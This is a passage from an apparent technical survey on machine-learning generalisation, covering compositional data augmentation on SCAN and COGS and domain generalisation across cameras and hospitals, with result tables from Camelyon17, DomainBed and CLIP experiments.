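One of Henry and colleagues' experimental tasks was to detect whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. Only about three in a million random 15-letter strings do, compared with about 78% of random 60-letter strings. They tested ordinary transformers on strings five times as long as those in training and found that, for the same total number of training symbols, using longer strings could be much more effective than using more strings. The experiments support the theorem's trend but not its exact figures, because its constants are very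 large and it assumes an idealised learner.

### Recombining the training data

The most direct form of augmentation for new combinations builds them from the training examples. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) does this by allowing two fragments to replace each other elsewhere if they occur in the same surroundings somewhere in the data. In SCAN, "walk" (output WALK) and "jump" (output JUMP) both occur as complete commands. The program therefore uses "walk left twice" (LTURN WALK LTURN WALK) to create "jump left twice" (LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP).

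The table gives the share of commands translated correctly on two versions of SCAN. "Add jump" is the version described above. In "around right", training includes "walk right" and "jump around left", but "around right" appears only in the test.

| Method | Add jump | Around right |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no augmentation | 0% | 0% |
| Same network, recombined examples | 87% | 82% |
| Transformer, mined templates | 47.8% | 20.3% |

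For add jump, Andreas's program added only 395 examples to the original 12,620. The additions included 5% of the test examples for add jump and 1% for around right, far too few for memorisation to explain the gains. But the method depends on a few examples in which "run", "walk" and "look" appear alone. Without them, the program would have no evidence that "jump" is a similar verb, and accuracy would return to zero.

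*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) objects that a network trained this way no longer has to generalise, because its training data now contain "jump" in longer commands. This is true, but it matters less to people who only need correct outputs. The program does the generalising, so the outputs can only be as reliable as the program's substitution rule.

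The rule fails in richer settings. The English word "record" is both a noun and a verb, which the program would count as evidence that nouns and verbs are interchangeable. In a version of SCAN set in a small world of coloured shapes, the same augmentation made performance worse. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) found that the augmentation created scenes with the missing red squares as targets but not the matching instructions, and that it removed all mentions of red circles.

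### Swapping words and their meanings

Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, worked out when such changes keep an example correct. Suppose an example's correctness depends only on each symbol's type and on which symbols match in meaning. Swapping two words of the same type throughout the example, along with the symbols that match them, preserves the types and the matches, so the new example is also correct.

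The swap has to go both ways. For example, a picture might have one yellow object and one green object, with the question "How many yellow objects?" and the answer 1. Swapping yellow and green in both the question and the picture keeps the answer correct. If yellow becomes green but green doesn't become yellow, the picture has two green objects and the answer 1 is wrong. A full swap is reversible, so these swaps are symmetries like the reorderings in the linear regression.

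The method infers the types and meanings from the data. It matches words with output symbols that often occur with them, and gives two words the same type if they share a context. With the extra examples, ordinary networks did about as well as specialised architectures on COGS, a test in which the model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The proof assumes the inferred types and meanings are right. The method also swaps only single symbols, so it cannot exchange whole phrases or create examples longer than those in the training data.

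### Grammars and templates

Architectural constraint can build the rules of combination into the model. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, learned a grammar whose rules produce a command and its output together. One rule turns any phrase followed by "twice" into that phrase's output, written two times:

$$X \text{ twice} \;\to\; X' \, X'$$

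The search starts with one rule for each training example, then repeatedly replaces rules with shorter, more general ones that can still produce every example. For SCAN, it ends with 20 rules. A correct set of rules works for every combination, including commands longer than any in training, for the same reason that the carry rule works at every length.

However, the rules can only join strings together. Formulas in COGS use numbered variables to show who did what, which such rules cannot produce without a separate processing step. The rules also have difficulty with idioms and words whose meaning depends on context. On real questions and commands, the grammar's output was usually correct, but it often produced none. Qiu and colleagues therefore used the grammar to generate training examples for T5, a pretrained language model. On two realistic tests, T5 trained this way did better than a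 system that combined T5 with the grammar directly, so the constraint was more useful as a source of augmented data than as part of the final predictor.

The templates in the SCAN table restrict the network's inputs instead, much as rescaled humidity did for climate networks. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) replaced many words with numbered slots, so the network's input often doesn't show whether a command contains "walk" or "jump". A program fills in the words afterwards. With 39% of the training data, accuracy on add jump was still 40.7%. The method makes mistakes when it hides the word "turn", because "turn around right" follows a different pattern from "walk around right".

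Katrapati and Shrivastava also report that models combining neural networks with explicit rules, and some models with separate pathways for verbs and modifiers, reach near-perfect scores on tests such as SCAN. They add that nobody has shown these designs work at scale beyond the benchmarks. The database estimator GRASP uses a similar modular design to estimate new joins from known tables, but its rule for combining the parts is known in advance.

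### More kinds of example, or more examples

A standard network can learn to generalise to new combinations without seeing the test combinations in training, if its training data are varied in the right way. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, studied a case from COGS in which phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and only as subjects in the test. They added training examples with other kinds of noun phrase that appear in both positions. Each row of the table includes the additions above it.

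| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of sentence, 60% more of them | 1.7% |
| Participle phrases ("a dog eating a bone") | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Adding 60% more sentences made no difference to accuracy, which was 2.1% without them. Adding verb tenses, which introduces no new kind of noun phrase, also had little effect compared with the variation between runs. A possible explanation is that a network trained on many kinds of noun phrase as both subject and object treats them as one category, and then extends the pattern to a kind that appeared in training only as an object.

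Moisio and colleagues also made 120 variants of SCAN of nearly equal size and trained transformers with about one million parameters on them. As the number of verbs or sentence patterns grew, accuracy on a new item of the same type rose from 0–3% to 60–90%. Irrelevant variety can lower accuracy when dataset size is fixed. With 90 extra verbs already present, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, because each pattern then had fewer examples.

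The same holds for images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognise two attributes of an object, such as its colour and shape. With three values for each attribute and two combinations seen per value, accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations, although in every dataset accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%. In a harder version with one combination per value, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% with four times as many images.

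Training networks on more of the possible combinations helped. Networks that had seen less than 10% of them did no better than chance on the rest. With 25% to 75% seen, accuracy on unseen combinations was 60% to 80%, and with more than 75% seen, it exceeded 90% on most datasets. These figures are biased upward because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

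A network needs far fewer combinations if its internal features are sums of one vector for each attribute, $u(\text{red, circle}) = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{circle}}$. The features of an unseen red triangle then follow from three known combinations:

$$u(\text{red, triangle}) = u(\text{red, circle}) - u(\text{blue, circle}) + u(\text{blue, triangle})$$

Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough in this case if the vectors are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. Ordinary networks developed this structure clearly only after training on more than 75% of the combinations, so a constraint that enforced it could greatly reduce the data needed.

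### What pretrained models have already seen

The largest language models are much better at such tasks than small networks trained from scratch. Moisio and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained language models had no trouble with the same COGS case. But subjects like "the pizza in the oven" are common in ordinary text, so the combination was new only relative to COGS's own training set. SCAN's commands are also made of common English words, and the test has been public since 2018, so the task itself may be in a current model's pretraining data.

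High scores from these models are therefore good evidence that they can do the tasks but weak evidence that they generalise to new combinations. A clearer test would be created after the model's training data were collected and would use invented words and operations, as Moisio and colleagues' variants of SCAN do. For arithmetic, the test would also have to prevent the model from running a program, because a program can add numbers of any length correctly whatever the network has learned.

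Uselis and colleagues tested how well large pretrained image models generalise to new combinations of attributes. They kept the features of CLIP and DINOv2 fixed and trained a small classifier on some of the combinations. Both models generalised better than a network trained from scratch, and accuracy on some attributes exceeded 90% even when the classifier was trained on only two combinations per value. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. Neither was reliable on every attribute, and both improved as the classifier's training data covered more combinations. Pretraining data also lack many combinations, since most pairings of an adjective and a noun never occur in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images.

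## Photographs from new cameras and hospitals

Nobody can fully list the ways a new camera or hospital changes an image. Lighting, lenses, dyes and scenery all differ, and no known formula turns one hospital's slides into another's. The object may also be in a different part of the frame, but that difference is easy to specify.

### An object in a different part of the frame

Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, trained networks on 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 photos centred in a 48-pixel-wide frame filled with the dataset's average colour. The networks then had to classify photos moved by up to 8 pixels in each direction, a shift small enough to keep the whole photo in the frame.

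Without augmentation, every architecture lost accuracy away from the centre. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, fell from 90.9% at the centre to 81.8% at the worst position. CaiT, a transformer, and ResMLP, which uses fully connected layers, lost as much as 30% to 50%. The next table shows accuracy at the centre. "Basic" augmentation flips photos at random and moves them by up to 4 pixels. "Advanced" augmentation also changes their colour and shape, erases patches and blends two photos together.

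| Network | No augmentation | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.9% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| CaiT | 77.6% | 87.7% | 97.3% |
| ResMLP | 80.0% | 87.7% | 96.0% |

With basic augmentation, a variant of ResNet-18 scored between 95.6% and 96.0% at every position, including shifts twice as large as any in training. With advanced augmentation, all the architectures became robust to large shifts, though ResMLP slightly less so. CaiT and ResMLP needed the small movements included in the advanced augmentation. When Gunasekar removed these, CaiT still reached 95.1% at the centre, but its robustness to shifts barely improved.

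ResNet-18's drop is surprising because convolution is equivariant to shifts, but the other parts of the network break this symmetry. To save computation, a typical network repeatedly halves the resolution by keeping every second position. Suppose a filter detects an edge and outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 1, 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the filter outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the same step gives 0, 0, 0, so the edge has disappeared. After five halvings, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are certain to be preserved.

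Blurring before each halving reduces the problem. Replacing each value with a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour turns the two results into 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, 0.25, 0.25, which still differ but have equal totals. However, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero can create new sharp edges, which the next halving can lose. In Gunasekar's tests, a ResNet with blurring was more robust than the ordinary one but not fully invariant.

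Image borders also provide information about position. At the edge of an image, part of the filter has nothing to cover, and the program usually fills the gap with zeros. In an image of uniform brightness 1, a filter that adds three neighbouring values outputs 3 in the interior but 2 at the edge. Later layers can use this difference to locate an object in the frame. Another cause may be batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages recorded during training. Replacing it with a method that does not need those averages reduced ResNet-18's worst drop from 9.0 to 3.5 points.

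On larger datasets, the architecture matters less. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found that convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on ImageNet were about equally invariant to changes in position and size. This invariance came mainly from the training photos, which already show objects in many places, and augmentation increased it further. Using shifts as the only augmentation gave most of the accuracy gain of standard augmentation, even in convolutional networks.

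### What to vary and what to keep

A program cannot imitate images from a new hospital simply by moving the images it has. Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect whether the centre of each image contains tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a standard network on images from three of the hospitals, with random flips as the only augmentation. The network correctly classified 96.6% of new images from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of images from the other two.

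*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) sorts the contents of such images by whether they vary between sites and whether they help predict the label at any site.

| | Helps to predict the label | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between sites | habitat; stage of the cancer | individual trees in the background; colour of the stain |
| Similar at all sites | the animal; shape of the cells | position of the animal; orientation of the tissue |

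Targeted augmentation randomises only the features that differ between sites and don't help predict the label. Generic augmentation, such as flipping, mostly varies irrelevant features that don't differ between sites, so it leaves the differences between sites in place. Methods that try to remove every difference between sites also destroy site-specific information that helps predict the label.

For wildlife photos from fixed cameras, Gao and colleagues cut out the animal and paste it onto a background from another camera that has also recorded that species. They may therefore move an elephant from one savanna to another, but not to a Guatemalan forest. This rule matches animals to habitats only roughly, but it needs no habitat labels. For tissue images, they express the colours in terms of the two dyes pathologists use, haematoxylin and eosin, and vary these at random. This imitates another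 laboratory's staining without changing the shapes of the cells. For bird recordings, they paste calls onto background sound from the same region and vary the microphone settings.

The next table shows results at new sites. The wildlife and bird scores are F1 scores (0 to 100) averaged over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The "best other method" column gives the best result from generic augmentation or from a method that suppresses all site differences.

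| Dataset | Training sites | Best other method | Any background | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos, F1 | 243 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Bird recordings, F1 | 9 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| Tissue images, accuracy | 3 | 75.3% | not tested | 90.5% |

The "any background" column shows the harm from erasing useful information. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from every camera lowered the score by 1.8 points compared with matching backgrounds to the species, and ignoring regions lowered it by 4.1 points for birds. Habitat matters most when the animal is blurred or partly hidden. Both unmatched versions still did much better than no augmentation, which scored 30.2 and 27.8.

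Some generic methods did worse than no augmentation. They included MixUp, which averages two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Gao and colleagues suggest that these methods also distort what the label depends on, for example by mixing the shapes of different cells.

### How the number of sites limits learning

A linear model explains why more photos from the same cameras don't solve the problem. Suppose each site has $p$ hidden traits, of which only a few affect the label, and that training covers $D$ sites with unlimited data from each. If $D$ is smaller than $p$, the model can recognise a training site by its irrelevant traits and use them in place of the useful ones, which fails at a new site. Let $K$ be the extra error of a model that ignores all site traits. Gao and colleagues proved the following about the expected extra error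 at new sites:

- With no augmentation or generic augmentation, it is at least $K(1 - D/p)$.
- With augmentation that randomises every site trait, it is exactly $K$, however many sites there are.
- With targeted augmentation, it falls roughly as $(\log D)/D$ once $D$ is large compared with the number of useful traits.

The simulation had 5 useful traits and 500 that were not useful. With 100 training sites, the first bound is $K(1 - 100/505) \approx 0.8K$, so the model has gained little from the useful traits. When the simulation had only 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation did help, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples.

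The result for targeted augmentation assumes that the irrelevant traits are known and that the program replaces them completely. It also requires more than three sites even if only one trait is useful, so it does not cover the experiment with three hospitals.

### Why plain training was hard to beat

Training on several sites and testing on others is called domain generalisation, and researchers have proposed many algorithms for it. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets. They found that carefully implemented plain training, which includes ordinary augmentation, matched the best algorithms on all seven. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing. A major source of inconsistency is how researchers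 choose settings such as the learning rate. Choosing them with data from the test site makes a method look better than it would be at an unseen site, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm without a rule for choosing them as incomplete.

Many of these algorithms, including CORAL and DANN, two of the methods tested on database queries, use a soft penalty to make a network's internal features similar across sites. The penalty can discard useful site differences such as habitat. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that it also competes with the training loss, raising error on familiar and new sites alike. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) proved a bound on error at new sites that depends on the model's complexity. They recommend plain training with ordinary regularisation, and choosing the regularisation strength by leaving out one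 training site at a time.

In a larger comparison, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022) trained over 85,000 models to test 19 methods on six datasets, including wildlife photos and Camelyon17. They studied three shifts: a misleading association in the training data, a condition with few training examples, and a condition with none. Augmentation and pretraining on ImageNet often gave large gains over plain training, while the special algorithms helped less. But no method was best everywhere. Pretraining did not help on Camelyon17 or the wildlife photos, and standard augmentation did poorly when the training set was small.

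Wiles and colleagues also found that randomly changing colours was essential on two sets of artificial 3D scenes but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17. This is compatible with the success of stain augmentation, because general colour changes can produce colours that no combination of the two dyes would give. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a model may waste capacity on unrealistic examples.

If no simple formula imitates the difference between sites, a network can learn to imitate it. CycleGAN, for example, redraws an image as if it came from another site. In the comparison by Wiles and colleagues, it was the most consistent method when the training data contained a misleading association.

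### Invariance to a learned transformation

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, turned such a learned transformation into a rule for the classifier. Let $G(x, e)$ be image $x$ as it would look at site $e$. They want a predictor that satisfies

$$f(x) = f(G(x, e)) \quad \text{for almost every image } x \text{ and every site } e$$

Their method has four steps:

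1. Train a network on images from the known sites to separate each image into its content and a short code for its style.
2. For each training image, keep the content, draw a new style code at random and generate a new image.
3. Train the classifier on the original image, with a penalty on the difference between its predictions for the two images.
4. Adjust the weight of the penalty during training, as Hounie and colleagues do, to bring the average difference within a fixed limit.

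ColoredMNIST is a set of coloured handwritten digits divided into three groups. In two of them, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and in the third the association between colour and label is reversed. Each group in turn serves as the test set. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the reversed group |
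|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| Plain training on generated images | 48.3% | 22.5% |
| Penalty with a fixed weight | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| Penalty with an adjusted weight | 68.5% | 63.5% |

On Camelyon17, the full method scored 94.8%, compared with 73.3% for plain training, because the learned transformation varied colour and brightness much as they vary between hospitals. On aerial photos of land use, it scored 52.3%, compared with 51.3%, probably because changing the style captures less of how those photos differ.

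The theory assumes that all differences between sites come from applying $G$ to the same underlying distribution of images, and that the correct label does not depend on the site. Under these assumptions, Robey and colleagues proved that training comes close to the lowest error an invariant predictor could achieve. The gap depends on the limit on the average difference, the flexibility of the network and the number of examples. However, the theorem treats $G$ as known, and a transformation learned from three hospitals may not produce the colours of a fourth. Like Hounie and colleagues' method, this one is augmentation rather than an architectural constraint, because it limits only the average difference.

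### Certificates for an unknown site

In *Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues adapt randomised smoothing, the noise-averaging method used against adversarial perturbations, to give a guarantee for individual images. They add the noise to the network's internal features instead of to the image. The formula for the safe radius is unchanged, but the radius is now how far the features can move without changing the predicted class.

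The proof holds for any network, but it covers a new hospital only if the change of hospital shifts the features by less than the certified radius. Nobody can check that before seeing the hospital's images. The radius also depends on the arbitrary scale of the features. Multiplying the features and the noise by ten, and dividing the next layer's weights by ten, leaves every prediction the same but makes the radius ten times as large.

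Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, provides a guarantee about the augmentation instead. The program searches for the most harmful change of stain within a range calculated from several hospitals. On Camelyon17, this gave 93.9% accuracy for whole slides, compared with 88.4% and 85.2% for two other kinds of stain augmentation and 63.9% for plain training. The range comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For $n$ independent samples with observed cumulative distribution $F_n$ and true distribution $F$, it states that

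$$\Pr\Big(\sup_t |F_n(t) - F(t)| > \epsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With three hospitals as the samples and 95% confidence, the bound $\epsilon$ is 0.78, which is too large to tell us much about a fourth hospital. Counting slides instead gives a much smaller $\epsilon$, but slides from one hospital are not independent samples of hospitals in general. Even a good bound would guarantee only that training covers the new hospital's stain, not that the predictions are correct.

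Gains on Camelyon17 depend heavily on the baseline. Plain training scored 73.3% in the experiments of Robey and colleagues but 94.7% in those of Ye and colleagues, who used DomainBed's version of it. Their method reached 95.4%, and 15 of the 16 other methods they compared, including plain training, scored between 93.5% and 95.5%. A 20-point gain over a weak baseline may therefore shrink to less than one point over a strong one.

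### Large pretrained models on the same tests

These rankings mostly come from small networks that were pretrained on ImageNet or not at all. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison on five DomainBed datasets with a version of CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million photos with their captions. They also split the test photos by how closely CLIP's features for each photo matched its features for the correct label before any further training. The last column is a wildlife-camera dataset, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

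| Method | All photos | Good match | Poor match | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 | 33.2 |
| Plain training | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 | 39.6 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 | 58.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Training that includes the test sites | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 92.4 |

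As in the old ranking, CORAL does no better than plain training, but plain training is no longer among the best methods. On average, it made CLIP worse, apparently because the model lost useful features it already had. The older plain-training scores on the same five datasets, listed in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), average 63.3%, only about two points below CLIP's score after plain training. The leading methods keep the model close to its pretrained state. MIRO does this for the internal features, and CLIPood for the weights and outputs.

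Even these methods depend on what CLIP has already learned. They do almost as well as models trained on the test sites when CLIP already matches the photos to their labels well, and far worse when it matches them poorly. On the wildlife cameras, CLIPood is still 34 points behind a model trained on photos from those cameras. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard tests are now too easy for large models, possibly because their pretraining data included the test photos. *WildIng* (2026) describes current wildlife models as still highly sensitive to new locations.

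Special training objectives may still prove useful. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept a pretrained network's features fixed and changed only the objective used to train on top of them. It reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets.

Targeted augmentation also helps large models, but less than it helps smaller networks. With a larger CLIP model, Gao and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1%, and the wildlife score from 43.5 to 45.5. Even before targeted augmentation, the larger model scored well above the smaller networks that had used it.

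Pretraining on medical images does not remove the influence of the hospital either. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study by de Jong and colleagues of ten models pretrained on tissue slides. For nine of the ten, a classifier could identify the hospital from the model's features with 93% to 99% accuracy. Kömen and colleagues later studied 20 such models. Those with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

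Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether this information affects diagnoses. They trained classifiers on the features of six pretrained models, using slides from two hospitals. The training sets ranged from ones where hospital and diagnosis were unrelated to ones where all slides with one diagnosis came from the same hospital. The test slides never had this association. Accuracy fell as the association grew stronger, although it fell little on one breast cancer dataset for CONCH and KEEP, which had learned from text as well as images.

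They then applied ComBat, a standard correction that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the features, then reverses the effect. It lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 cases. In the worst case, KEEP's score on that breast cancer dataset fell from 85.7 to 77.2, probably because the correction also removed information about the disease. In the best case, on a different dataset, CONCH's score rose from 66.2 to 74.0.

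A more direct way to get examples is to record the same tissue with several stains and scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tunes pretrained models on such matched images and reports that they become more robust and more accurate. The matched images show real differences between laboratories without requiring a formula for the shift, but producing them requires staining or scanning the tissue again.
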